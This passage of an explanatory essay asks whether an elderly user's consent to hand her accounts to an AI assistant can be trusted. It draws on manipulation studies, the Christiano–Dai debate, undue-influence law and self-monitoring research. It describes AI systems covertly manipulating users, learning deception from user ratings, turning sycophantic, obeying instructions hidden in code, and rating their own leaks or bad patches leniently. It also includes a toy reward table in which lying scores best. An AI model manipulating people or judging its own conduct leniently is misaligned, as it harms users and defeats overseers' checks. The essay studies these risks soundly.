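### What a yes is worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a checker starts out 70 percent sure that the request is untainted. People who have decided freely say yes 95 percent of the time, and the rest hesitate or misunderstand the question. Write *y* for the chance that somebody with a tainted request says yes. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that the request is untainted once Ruth has said yes:

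(0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × *y*)

If Daniel has threatened Ruth and someone asks her in private, she may say so. With *y* at 30 percent, a yes raises the checker's confidence from 70 percent to about 88 percent. If the assistant has manipulated her and she hasn't noticed, she will say yes because she believes it. With *y* at 90 percent, a yes raises the checker's confidence from 70 percent to only about 71 percent.

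| Why the request might be tainted | Chance of a yes if it is | Untainted, after a yes | Untainted, after a no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat, and someone asks in private | 30% | 88% | 14% |
| Threat, and Daniel is in the room | 95% | 70% | 70% |
| Manipulation she has not noticed | 90% | 71% | 54% |
| Manipulation that has left her surer than most free people | 98% | 69% | 85% |

The last row follows from the same formula, though it looks odd. If an assistant's influence removes the ordinary doubts that free people have, a confident yes is slight evidence that the request isn't free, and a hesitant answer is evidence that it is.

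A real checker doesn't know which row applies. Suppose the 30 percent combines a 5 percent chance of a threat and a 25 percent chance of manipulation that Ruth hasn't noticed. If Ruth says yes in private, the chance of a threat falls below 2 percent, but the chance of manipulation stays at about 25 percent. The private question is well worth asking, but it mostly just reduces suspicion of Daniel. Xu and colleagues were nearly right to dismiss surface consent when the danger is the assistant's own influence, but not when the danger is a threat.

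Asking Ruth again doesn't help much, because the same belief produces every answer. Even if each answer were a separate piece of evidence, it would take twenty-two yeses from a possibly manipulated Ruth to match one private yes from a possibly threatened Ruth.

### When the answer is a judgment

A checker could ask Ruth for more than a yes, such as how strongly she wants to hand over the accounts. In an online exchange with Wei Dai, a programmer who writes about AI and philosophy, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described how an AI might treat such statements. Dai had imagined an attacker who tells an AI to talk with Christiano, for a very long time if necessary, until he adopts some ideology. The attacker's messages would look like ordinary conversation, and Dai asked how Christiano's own AI could distinguish them from it.

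Christiano's model has three quantities:

- X is the judgment that the person would reach after ideal deliberation.
- X′ is the judgment that the person actually reaches and states.
- X″ is the AI's best guess at X, which it makes after seeing X′ and then acts on.

The attacker sends the person a message M that distorts X′, hoping that X″ will follow. Christiano argues that this fails if the person's AI knows everything the attacker knows. If the attacker could foresee that M would push X″ upward, the AI could foresee it too and would correct for it, so the attacker can't predictably move X″ in any direction. If reading M shifts X′ predictably, the AI knows that X′ has become less informative about X.

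Suppose Ruth rates her wish to hand over the accounts at 9 on a scale from 0 to 10, and that reminders about the gas bill raise the number people state by 4 on average. An AI that knows about the reminders and their usual effect would guess that her considered judgment is nearer 5. If the reminders raised everybody's number by exactly 4, the AI could subtract 4 and lose no information. But if the effect varies from person to person, some information is lost, because the AI can't tell how much to subtract for Ruth. In the worst case, the reminders bring everybody to 9, whatever they would have concluded for themselves. The AI then learns nothing about X from Ruth's 9 and has to rely on what it knew from elsewhere.

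The argument assumes that X exists, that the AI is honestly trying to estimate it, and that the AI knows as much as the attacker, including that M came from an attacker. Christiano expects that an AI about as sophisticated as the attacker can recognise such messages, but he had in mind an AI that defends its user against somebody else. In Ruth's case, the same system sends the messages and estimates X. If it is deceptive, it knows how far it has shifted her answer and has no reason to correct for that. Even if it is honest and has the same log, it doesn't treat a kind remark about a gas bill as something to correct for.

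Christiano listed three complications himself. First, nobody has defined the ideal deliberation that would produce X, and he suspects that people do it together, which would make Ruth's X depend on her friends as well. Second, deferring to a person is quite different from treating her judgment as evidence about X. When Ruth says "stop", a corrigible assistant stops, whereas an assistant that only collects evidence might weigh the word and carry on. Third, other people's behaviour is also evidence about X, and the attacker may know more about those people than the defender does. A company that has watched thousands of pensioners respond to its assistant knows things about Ruth's likely response that her bank does not.

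Dai raised a harder case, in which the attacker argues for a false philosophical claim and neither the person nor her AI can find the error. The question of how much independence is worth may be such a case. Ruth's AI could know every message she received and still be unable to tell what she should have concluded from them.

### Whether people notice

The gap between 88 and 71 percent depends on how often influenced people fail to notice the influence. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of this. It reports a randomised trial in which 233 participants each worked through three invented situations, about either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional troubles, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked with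 an AI assistant for at least ten turns, and rated the options again.

All the assistants ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. One was neutral and tried to help. Another had a hidden aim. It was told it would earn 100 points for steering the participant to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other two and none for the good one. The third had the same aim plus a list of established psychological tactics.

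| | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted to a harmful option, purchases | 35.8% | 62.3% | 59.6% |
| Shifted to a harmful option, emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Found the assistant helpful, purchases | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Found the assistant helpful, emotional | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive, purchases | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
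| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive, emotional | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

The paper's abstract and results section give different figures for the first row. The results section gives 28.3 percent for the neutral assistant and 61.4 percent for the one with a hidden aim. The effect is substantial either way. The results section reports a Cohen's *h* between 0.64 and 0.68, on a measure of the difference between two proportions where 0.5 counts as medium and 0.8 as large.

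Adding the tactics to a hidden aim did not shift more people to harmful options. In the purchase scenarios, it roughly doubled the share who mentioned a hidden motive, so the aim was harder to spot without the tactics. In the emotional scenarios, the differences in the share who mentioned a motive were small enough to be chance.

To use these figures in the earlier calculation, suppose that everyone who mentioned a hidden motive would have answered no to "Is this your own decision?" and everyone else would have answered yes. A yes would then raise the checker's 70 percent to about 76 percent in the condition where participants mentioned hidden motives most often (purchases, with tactics), and to between 71 and 72 percent with a plain hidden aim. This conversion is rough because Sabour and colleagues didn't ask participants about hidden motives, and a direct question might have brought out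 more suspicion. On the other hand, the percentages include people whom the assistant didn't influence, and those it did influence may have noticed less.

The trial used hypothetical choices, short conversations and assistants instructed to manipulate people, so it can't show how often an ordinary assistant would do this to Ruth. But in the purchase scenarios, people with lower self-esteem were somewhat more likely to shift to a harmful option, a result that fits her uncomfortably well.

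Shoppers don't seem to notice much more. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes two randomised studies in which 2,012 participants shopped in a realistic online store, some of them with a chatbot that covertly promoted sponsored products. The chatbots were highly effective, and few participants detected the steering. Labelling the products "Sponsored" did not solve this. The paper suggests that shoppers saw that a product was sponsored but didn't connect this with the way the chatbot argued for it. Ruth might likewise know that the assistant's maker profits from heavier use and still take the remark about her gas bill as simple kindness.

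A checker might instead ask about the assistant's tactics, such as whether it ever frightened Ruth, made her feel guilty or rushed her. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants read cards that favoured one side of a question. Others talked with the model, which had a covert goal. In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear and guilt. In the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive.

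The researchers used another language model as a judge. On questions of public policy, it flagged such tactics in 30.3 percent of the first version's replies and 8.8 percent of the second's. Both versions moved people more than the cards did on several measures, but the researchers found no significant difference between them. A list of the tactics Ruth remembers may therefore be a poor measure of how far the assistant moved her.

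The pattern did not hold everywhere. Instructions to manipulate made the model better at strengthening people's beliefs about investments. On health supplements, only the model with those instructions beat the cards at reversing people's preferences. The model without them did worse than the cards at strengthening preferences. Akbulut and colleagues also measured changes in belief and behaviour whatever their cause, so some may have come from good arguments.

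### When influence feels like information

The most persuasive AI conversations may feel like learning something. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked with a persuader for about 15 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human.

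The AI systems moved people 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did, 5.6 points further than the winners of a persuasion tournament, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. They also moved people 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had helped choose the issues, had done paid research and stood to win up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with a chat about something unrelated, while talking with a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

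The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the number of claims they make. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers restricted them to the length and speed of human messages, the systems made about 12 and no longer outperformed debaters who had practised against the AI. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted the size of the effect better than the number of accurate claims did.

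Participants were poor judges of whether what they heard was true. Whether they felt that the persuader had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Their feeling of having learned a lot was linked as closely to false claims as to true ones. So if Ruth says that the assistant taught her a great deal and never lied to her, she is describing her experience honestly, but a checker learns almost nothing about whether the claims were true. This kind of persuasion isn't necessarily improper, because much of what the AI systems said was accurate, and a person may change her mind for good reasons after hearing 37 claims.

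The effects also faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of the participants about the same policies again, five to ten months after the conversations. The effect of talking with an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking with a human was no longer detectable. If Ruth had spoken with the assistant only once, a checker who asked her six months later would probably hear something close to her original view. But she has spoken with it most evenings for eight months, and the researchers say nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect. The persuaders in the study were also strangers to the participants, whereas Ruth trusts her assistant.

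### What happens in ordinary use

In all these experiments, researchers told the AI to persuade. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead examined 1.5 million conversations that ordinary users had with Anthropic's assistant Claude during one week of December 2025. To protect the users' privacy, other Claude models read the conversations and rated their potential for three kinds of harm: distorting the user's picture of reality, replacing the user's value judgments with the AI's, and leading the user to hand over to the AI actions that express her values.

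Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort reality, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1 percent of those about software. The models also rated how far users treated the AI as an authority. The paper's example of a moderate case is a user who tells the AI "you know better than me", much like what Ruth wrote.

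In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a thumbs-up more often than average. This doesn't prove that people prefer to be misled, because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply. But it does make it more plausible that a manipulated person says yes more readily than a free one, as in the last row of the first table.

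Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048 percent of the conversations, a user had adopted a false belief, often a conspiracy theory that the AI had confirmed. Most of these users kept believing it, even after ending relationships or losing money over it. In 0.018 percent, a user had taken an action that did not express their values. These users often noticed quickly. They sent a partner or relative a message the AI had drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me". Ruth is less likely to react this way to her own request, because it comes with a settled belief that she can't manage.

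The researchers found no case in the 1.5 million conversations in which the AI had actually distorted somebody's value judgments, but they warn against reading this as good news. Their method counts a distortion only if the user recognises it and says so in the same conversation, and a person who hasn't noticed her values shift will never do that. In effect, the method relies on users to volunteer the answer "no" to the question that the checker asks Ruth. The rated sample apparently did contain some cases, because the paper gives an approval rate for them, which is well below average.

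Single transcripts also don't show what a user valued beforehand, whether she acted on the advice or how she changed from one month to the next. Each of Ruth's evenings would be rated separately. The evening of the tax letter would score nothing, the evening when the assistant sympathised about figures might count as mild, and no rating would cover the eight months as a whole.

The low rates are relevant to the 70 percent starting point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds limited systematic evidence that manipulation by AI is widespread in the real world. A checker might therefore assume that 99 percent of ordinary requests are untainted. With *y* at 90 percent, a yes would raise this to 99.05 percent. The checker could be confident about most users, but almost entirely because of the starting assumption, not because of anything they said. A figure taken from ordinary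 requests is hard to justify for a request to remove human approval that comes after months of growing reliance.

### Why a sincere answer can be wrong

People can be wrong about the causes of their choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes shoppers who examined four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and picked the one they thought best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices by inferring a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would. Ruth may say that she is tired and that the assistant is good with figures. Her neighbour would probably guess the same, so her explanation is weaker evidence of what caused her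 choice than it seems.

People can reconstruct their memory of the conversation itself in a similar way. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which people discussed policy with a persuasive chatbot. A notice disclosing the chatbot's persuasive intent made the chatbot less persuasive, but about a fifth of the people who saw the notice later failed to recall it correctly. In the group that saw no label, 29.5 percent said they had seen one identifying the chatbot as an AI. Almost all of them knew they had been talking to an AI, so some may have inferred that there had been a label. Ruth could just as sincerely remember the assistant warning her about the risks when it had not.

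People can even defend choices they did not make. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed participants pairs of photographed faces and asked which was more attractive. Sometimes they secretly handed the participant the rejected photograph and asked them to explain the choice. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of these swaps, and many gave reasons for preferring the face they had turned down. The researchers called this choice blindness. In later work, people who had accepted a swapped face tended to prefer it when they chose again. These findings are a good reason not to let the assistant write the confirmation. If it asks, "You said in March that you'd rather not deal with bills. Is that still right?", Ruth may agree, explain why, and come to hold the view more firmly, even if she said something different in March.

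Critics think that these experiments show less than they seem to. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that the shoppers may have compared the stockings one after another and reported truthfully that the last pair seemed best. If so, the shoppers knew their immediate reason but not what caused it. That is a fair defence of self-reports about reasons, but it doesn't help the checker much, because the assistant's influence is the kind of cause that a person could miss in the same way. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report their thoughts more accurately while they are having them than when they explain them later. A note that Ruth wrote in the fourth month may therefore be better evidence than what she remembers now. People also care far less about choosing between strangers' faces than about control of their savings, so Ruth might be harder to fool.

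The way someone asks can make a large difference. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with the faces in 2013, but for some choices an interviewer first helped participants recall in detail how they had chosen. With that help, participants detected 80 percent of the swaps. A checker could do something similar by asking Ruth when she first thought of giving up her approvals, what had just happened, and what she used to like about doing the accounts herself. If this brought *y* down from 90 percent to 50, a yes would raise the checker's 70 percent to 82. If the questions also unsettled some free people, so that only 80 percent of all free people said yes, a yes would raise it only to 79. Ruth's task is also harder than that of Petitmengin's participants, who only had to remember which face they had picked a moment earlier.

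## Can the AI judge its own influence?

Ruth may be unable to say how the assistant changed her mind, but the assistant has a word-for-word record of conversations that she only partly remembers. It may also be able to predict how people respond to remarks like its own, since it learned from an enormous amount of human writing. A bank clerk would need days to read the same record and might miss a pattern spread over two hundred evenings.

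### The case for trusting it

In his exchange with Dai, Christiano argued that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. This is clearest when an attacker writes many candidate messages, predicts how the target would react to each, and sends the most effective. A defender that predicts reactions equally well will foresee the message's likely effect. It can then explain the error if the message is misleading, or help the target follow her own policy for responding to threats if the message is a threat.

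If the same assistant both advises Ruth and judges the advice, it has the same skill in both roles. It could report any prediction it used in choosing a remark about the gas bill.

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, gives a reason to think an AI would also be willing to report its influence. He imagines an AI whose goal is to do whatever its principal currently wants. Following the principal's last instruction is only a means to that goal, so the AI has no clear reason to stop the principal from changing it. Principals also always want not to be manipulated, so avoiding manipulation becomes part of the goal, and probably matters more than any single instruction. Herd would add an explicit instruction not to manipulate, and would have the AI say what it takes the word to mean so that it and the principal can agree on a definition. He thinks language models already understand manipulation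 well enough for this.

### The rules that developers publish

Some developers already give their models instructions of this kind. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution describing how it wants Claude to behave. Anthropic defines manipulation as attempting to influence someone's beliefs or actions "through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". By default, Claude should never "psychologically manipulate users against their own interests", even if a company that builds a product on Claude tells it to. Examples include false urgency, threats and exploiting emotions. Anthropic also counts selective emphasis and technically true statements as deception if Claude uses them to create a false impression.

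The constitution gives Claude a check to apply to itself. Anthropic calls it a "red flag for manipulation" if Claude is trying to influence someone in ways it wouldn't feel comfortable sharing, or in ways it expects would upset the person if they found out.

A deceptive assistant would fail this check if it applied it honestly, but it has no reason to. Ruth's honest assistant would pass, because it would happily show her every remark it made and expect her to be grateful, as she probably would be. The definition of manipulation doesn't cover its behavior either, because the definition covers attempts to influence and this assistant was only trying to be kind. Other parts of the constitution fit Ruth's case better. Anthropic wants Claude to foster independent thinking over reliance on Claude, and thinks that depending on an AI is healthy only if people's trust responds to how reliable the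 AI is. Ruth has good evidence that the assistant is reliable with bills, but that evidence doesn't support her belief that she can't manage them herself.

OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes models that use good judgment while remaining "faithful to human intent and oversight". The company reorganised the document around five values, including human agency. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, this means models should help users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals. An earlier version included the aim of "avoiding steering users with an agenda".

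One example from the new Spec would have helped Ruth. *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (Infobae, 2026) describes a model that helps someone compare job offers. It may rely on priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it states those assumptions and lets the person correct them. Ruth's assistant could have told her in the fifth month that it was assuming she found approvals a burden, and she could have disagreed while she still had some confidence. But in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases.

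Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. *HUMANAGENCYBENCH* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 20 models supported their users' agency in six respects. In the tests for value manipulation, a simulated user held an unusual value, such as a fondness for palindromic numbers, and had to weigh it against a conventional benefit such as money. A model scored badly if it steered the user towards the conventional benefit. Anthropic's models scored best overall but worst on these tests.

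That result is hard to interpret. Someone with a fondness for palindromic numbers might welcome a reminder of what she was losing by it, so a low score doesn't prove manipulation. The scores came from another AI model and barely changed when the researchers reworded its instructions, so the model was consistent, but its judgments could still be wrong. The test also covered only models from 2025 or earlier. Still, the result is a reason to measure how a model behaves before relying on its developer's instructions.

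### What skill leaves out

Christiano's argument is about an assistant's ability to recognise its own manipulation, but a deceptive assistant could recognise it perfectly and deny it. Herd's argument is meant to rule out such an assistant. A commenter objected that it assumes the hard part is already solved, because it starts with an AI whose goal really is to do what its principal wants. The difficult case is an AI whose developers got the goal slightly wrong, which may know that its principal objects to manipulation and still expect to gain from manipulating them.

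The commenter gave the example of an AI that tries to follow as many instructions as possible, and so wants people to give it easy ones. For Ruth's assistant, "take over the accounts and stop asking me" might be such an instruction. Herd replied that the AI's goal only needs to be roughly right at first, because developers can question the AI at length, ask whether it is waiting to seize power, and fix its faults while they still control it. The commenter thought that an AI with the wrong fault would lie in its answers. They agreed that some imperfect AIs would help people correct them, but disagreed about how close to right the goal has to be. Either way, Herd's argument relies on experts who have time to experiment and can alter the system, and Ruth isn't in that position.

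An AI that sincerely tries to do what Ruth wants can also have too narrow an idea of what she might want. Suppose the assistant thinks she must want either automatic payments or fewer notifications. If she objects to automatic payments, it concludes that she wants fewer notifications. It has learned from her objection, but it never considers that she might want to stay in charge.

The equal-skill argument has another gap, which matters more for the honest assistant. Christiano's attacker predicts the effect of a message and chooses the message for that effect. Training instead selects habits by reinforcing whatever earned high scores across many conversations. The resulting model doesn't need to predict how a habit will affect a retired school secretary over eight months, so it can be better at influencing people than at recognising that it has done so.

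The record doesn't show what Ruth would otherwise have wanted, either. Christiano considered a related difficulty, in which an attacker thinks of several natural things to say and always sends the one that pushes the target furthest towards some conclusion. A capable defender can see that each message pushes that way, and after a while it will notice that the errors do too. But it can't see the messages the attacker discarded, so it may be unable to tell whether somebody selected the messages or whether honest discussion would have led to the same conclusion.

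The developers of Ruth's assistant could partly reconstruct the discarded messages by taking the log up to the moment when she said she was hopeless with figures and having the same model write a hundred new replies. If ninety of them encouraged her to keep trying, the sympathetic reply she received would look unusual, and a run of such unusual replies would be suspicious. But if ninety of them sympathised, the one she received would look normal, even though the habit of sympathising may be what wore down her confidence. This test compares the assistant's conduct with its habits, so it can't show whether the habits are harmful.

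### A model of the uncompromised person

Dai suggested a way to estimate the missing comparison, as a guess at what Christiano had in mind. An AI would model what an uncompromised Wei Dai might naturally say. If he said something very unlikely under that model, the AI would treat it as possible evidence that an AI-powered attack had compromised him. Christiano answered that he would rather look at the likely effects of a message than try to judge whether the speaker was compromised.

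An example with invented numbers shows what such a model could do in Ruth's case. Suppose a checker starts with a 5 percent suspicion that something has compromised her judgment. A model built from letters she wrote before she had the assistant gives an uncompromised Ruth a 0.5 percent chance of making a request like this within a year, and the checker puts the chance for a compromised Ruth at 10 percent. Once she makes the request, the suspicion rises to

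(0.05 × 0.10) / (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.005)

or about 51 percent. But suppose the checker builds the model from the eight months of conversation instead. By the end of them she often says that she can't manage, so this model gives an uncompromised Ruth an 8 percent chance of making the request. The suspicion then rises only from 5 percent to about 6, because the model has learned the assistant's influence as part of her character. The assistant has plenty of these later data and perhaps none from before.

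The model built from old letters makes the opposite mistake. If Ruth's eyesight had failed and she had genuinely changed her mind, it would rate her request just as suspicious. To avoid this, the model would have to predict how she would change on her own and through conversations with people who weren't manipulating her.

Dai worried about what such predictions would do to people. Suppose he changes his mind in a way the model hadn't predicted, and wants to tell Christiano. His own AI might warn him that saying so would make Christiano's AI suspicious and could get him blocked, and ask whether he was sure. If many people had such filters, moral and philosophical progress would depend more on the filters' predictions than on what people thought. Poor early models might also be hard to replace, since nobody could tell an honest proposal for improving them from another attack. Christiano expected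 people to put off most of this moral deliberation until the dangerous period of AI development was over, but Ruth can't put off dealing with her bills until then.

A filter could affect Ruth in the same way. She might learn which requests lead to awkward questions and stop making them, even when she had good reasons to make them. If the assistant ran the filter, it could also help her phrase a request to pass the filter, and might count this as good service.

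### What training rewards

Developers can penalise manipulation during training, but only the kinds they can define and detect. The invented example of Ruth's assistant, which scores 100 if she gives up her approvals and 60 if she keeps them, illustrates the possible effect of this limit. In this version, lying to her or repeatedly mentioning the gas bill lowers the 100 to 98, while sympathy carries no penalty. The last three columns of the table show the assistant's expected score.

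| What the assistant does | Chance she gives up approvals | No penalty | 20 points off for lying | 20 points off for lying or repeated reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the subject alone | 50% | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Invents a fraud warning | 90% | 94.2 | 74.2 | 74.2 |
| Keeps mentioning the gas bill | 70% | 86.6 | 86.6 | 66.6 |
| Sympathises whenever she doubts herself | 65% | 86 | 86 | 86 |

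Without a penalty, the assistant does best by lying. A penalty for lying makes the reminders the best choice, and a penalty for both lying and reminders makes sympathy the best choice. Each penalty stops the behaviour it targets, and Ruth is better off without the invented fraud warning. But she still gives up her approvals more often than she would if the assistant left the subject alone. The developers could penalise sympathy too, but sympathy is often what a worried person needs.

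Training on users' approval can reward manipulation more directly. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on ratings from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive to get good ratings. Even when only 2 percent of the simulated users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. Using another model to filter out bad replies during training helped in some settings but backfired in others, and sometimes the manipulation became subtler.

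The users in that experiment weren't real, but something milder happened with real users in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which helped weaken the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Developers have known about the problem since then, but the temptation to train on user ratings remains if, as Sharma and colleagues found, users rate potentially disempowering conversations above average.

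This matters for self-assessment because Ruth can rate the assistant's verdict like any other reply. She would probably prefer "This was your own decision" to "I may have worn down your confidence". An assistant that has learned to please her has the same reason to give the first verdict as it had to sympathise with her about figures.

### How models rate their own work

A model may judge its own actions leniently even when it isn't trying to please anyone. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They define self-attribution bias as a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as the model's own.

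In the main tests, a model wrote a patch, meaning a small change to a program that is supposed to fix a fault. It then rated the patch in one of the following ways:

- In a new conversation, where the patch appeared in the user's message.
- In the same conversation, one turn after writing the patch.
- In the same reply in which it wrote the patch.

Automated tests had already established which patches worked, so the researchers could measure how well the model's ratings separated good patches from bad ones. They used a score called AUROC, which is roughly the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen good patch above a randomly chosen bad one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The score was 0.99 when the model rated the patch in a new conversation, 0.92 when it did so one turn after writing it, and 0.89 when it did so in the same reply. The score fell mainly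 because the model's ratings of its bad patches rose more than its ratings of good ones.

The researchers also hid instructions in the code meant to make a model write insecure patches, and kept the cases where the model obeyed. In one setting, self-attribution made the model five times as likely to approve such a patch. In tests where models handled email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when it had just leaked them itself. Swings in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

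Telling a model "you wrote this" had little effect on its average ratings, which stayed within about half a point out of ten whether the researchers named it, another model or nobody as the author. The bias appeared mainly when the patch was in the conversation as the model's own earlier output, and it was strongest when the model really had written the patch. When the researchers put another model's patch in that position, the bias often disappeared and the AUROC stayed at 0.99. Developers who test a self-monitoring system on ready-made examples could therefore wrongly conclude that it works well.

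Khullar and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 different amounts of room to reason before it rated the risk of code, and found that more reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias. They don't know what causes the bias, and it didn't appear in every combination of model and task. They think the models they tested are very unlikely to be scheming. An assistant can therefore be lenient with itself without planning to deceive, which is the concern with Ruth's honest assistant.

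These tests mostly involved code and the use of software tools, so we can only infer that a model would also be lenient about its own persuasion. The inference is reasonable because the bias appeared in several kinds of task, including some ratings of essays on ethical questions. But Khullar and colleagues studied only short, simple exchanges. Over eight months of messages, the bias might grow, or it might fade as the early messages got further back. There is also no automated test for whether Ruth's request is uncoerced, so nobody could calculate an AUROC for the assistant's verdicts.

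An assistant's review of its own influence can be useful even if it is lenient, provided it finds something. Suppose a checker is 70 percent sure that a request is untainted, and that the assistant admits to improper influence in 10 percent of tainted cases and 2 percent of untainted ones. An admission lowers the checker's confidence to about 32 percent, while a report of nothing wrong raises it only to about 72 percent. On these invented numbers, it makes sense to ask the assistant and take an admission seriously, but a clean report is very weak evidence that the request is untainted.

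### Asking another AI

The simplest improvement is to give the log to a new copy of the same model in a separate conversation, presented as somebody else's work. Khullar and colleagues found that this largely avoids the bias they measured, and it requires few extra resources. At a minimum, Ruth's assistant should not review itself at the end of the conversation in which it persuaded her.

A new copy may still favour the assistant's work for other reasons. Khullar and colleagues distinguish self-attribution bias from self-preference, which is a model's tendency to choose its own outputs over alternatives. Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4 could recognise its own writing, and linked this to its preference for that writing. Wataoka and colleagues traced the preference to familiarity, because models give higher scores to predictable text and their own text is predictable to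 them. If so, a new copy may rate the assistant's sympathetic replies highly simply because it would have written something similar.

The new copy also has the same training, and so the same standard for what counts as manipulation. If that training led the assistant to treat agreeing with a discouraged person as kind, the copy will probably do the same, even when it reads the log in a separate conversation.

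A model from another company is a better choice, since its developer made different decisions and doesn't profit from Ruth's heavier use of the assistant. But it isn't fully independent. Developers train their models on much of the same human writing, and several of them have used people's ratings to make the models more agreeable. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found in 2025 that models also favour outputs from similar systems. A second reviewer adds less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the first reviewer misses 40 of every 100 tainted requests. If the second has the same miss rate but its mistakes are unrelated, it will catch 24 of those 40. If shared training makes it miss 32, it will catch only 8.

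People who use several AI reviewers should therefore find out how often the reviewers are wrong about the same cases, which requires cases where the right answer is known. Researchers can create some by instructing an assistant to manipulate volunteers. Cases of slow, unplanned influence like Ruth's are much harder to create, and reviewers that do well on deliberate manipulation may all miss them.

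Every AI reviewer also reads the same log. It can count how often the assistant mentioned the gas bill and notice that nobody suggested an independent adviser, and both findings would help a human checker. But the log doesn't show how Ruth talked about money before she had the assistant, or what she tells her neighbour now. If the reviewer questions her directly, it will get some new evidence, but it is another AI and may influence her answers.

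## How do law and medicine check a decision that an adviser may have shaped?

English judges have been deciding for more than two centuries whether trusted people took advantage of those who relied on them. Such claims are hard to prove partly because undue influence happens "behind closed doors without witnesses" (California Courts, 2024), so judges rarely learn exactly what an adviser said. In certain circumstances, they infer that he misused his position unless he can show otherwise, and his own word that he behaved well doesn't settle the matter.

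### Making the adviser explain

English law recognizes two forms of undue influence. One is improper pressure, such as an unlawful threat, and probably includes Daniel's threat to evict his mother. The other is taking unfair advantage of influence gained over someone through a relationship. Lawyers often speak of "actual" and "presumed" undue influence. These labels describe how the person complaining proves undue influence, and Lord Clyde complained in the Etridge case that they "confuse definition and proof". Under either label, the court must conclude at the end of the trial that somebody did misuse influence.

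Normally, a complainant who alleges undue influence has to prove it. Lord Nicholls, in his leading opinion in the House of Lords case Etridge, explained that proving two facts will usually be enough. The first is that the complainant trusted the other party with her financial affairs, or that he had gained ascendancy over her. The second is that the transaction calls for an explanation because the relationship doesn't readily account for it. Once she has proved both, the other party has to produce evidence that he did not abuse her trust.

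In Bainbrigge v Browne (1881), an impoverished father persuaded his children to use their future inheritance as security for his mortgage debts. The judge had no direct evidence that the father had pressed them. But none of the children was fully free of his control or seemed to know anything about business, so the judge put the burden on him to justify the arrangement. The father never came to court, and the children won.

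For some relationships, the person complaining doesn't have to prove the influence. Judges presume it between parent and child, guardian and ward, trustee and beneficiary, solicitor and client, and doctor and patient. The stronger party may not dispute the influence but can still show that they didn't misuse it. Judges don't presume influence between husbands and wives, because it isn't strange for one to give the other a large benefit.

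AI assistants aren't on the list either, but Ruth could use the facts to prove that she trusted the assistant. Lord Nicholls said the question is how much trust one person placed in the other, whatever type of relationship they had. One of his examples was a secretary and companion who took advantage of her elderly employer. Their relationship was fairly similar to the one Ruth had with the assistant in the evenings.

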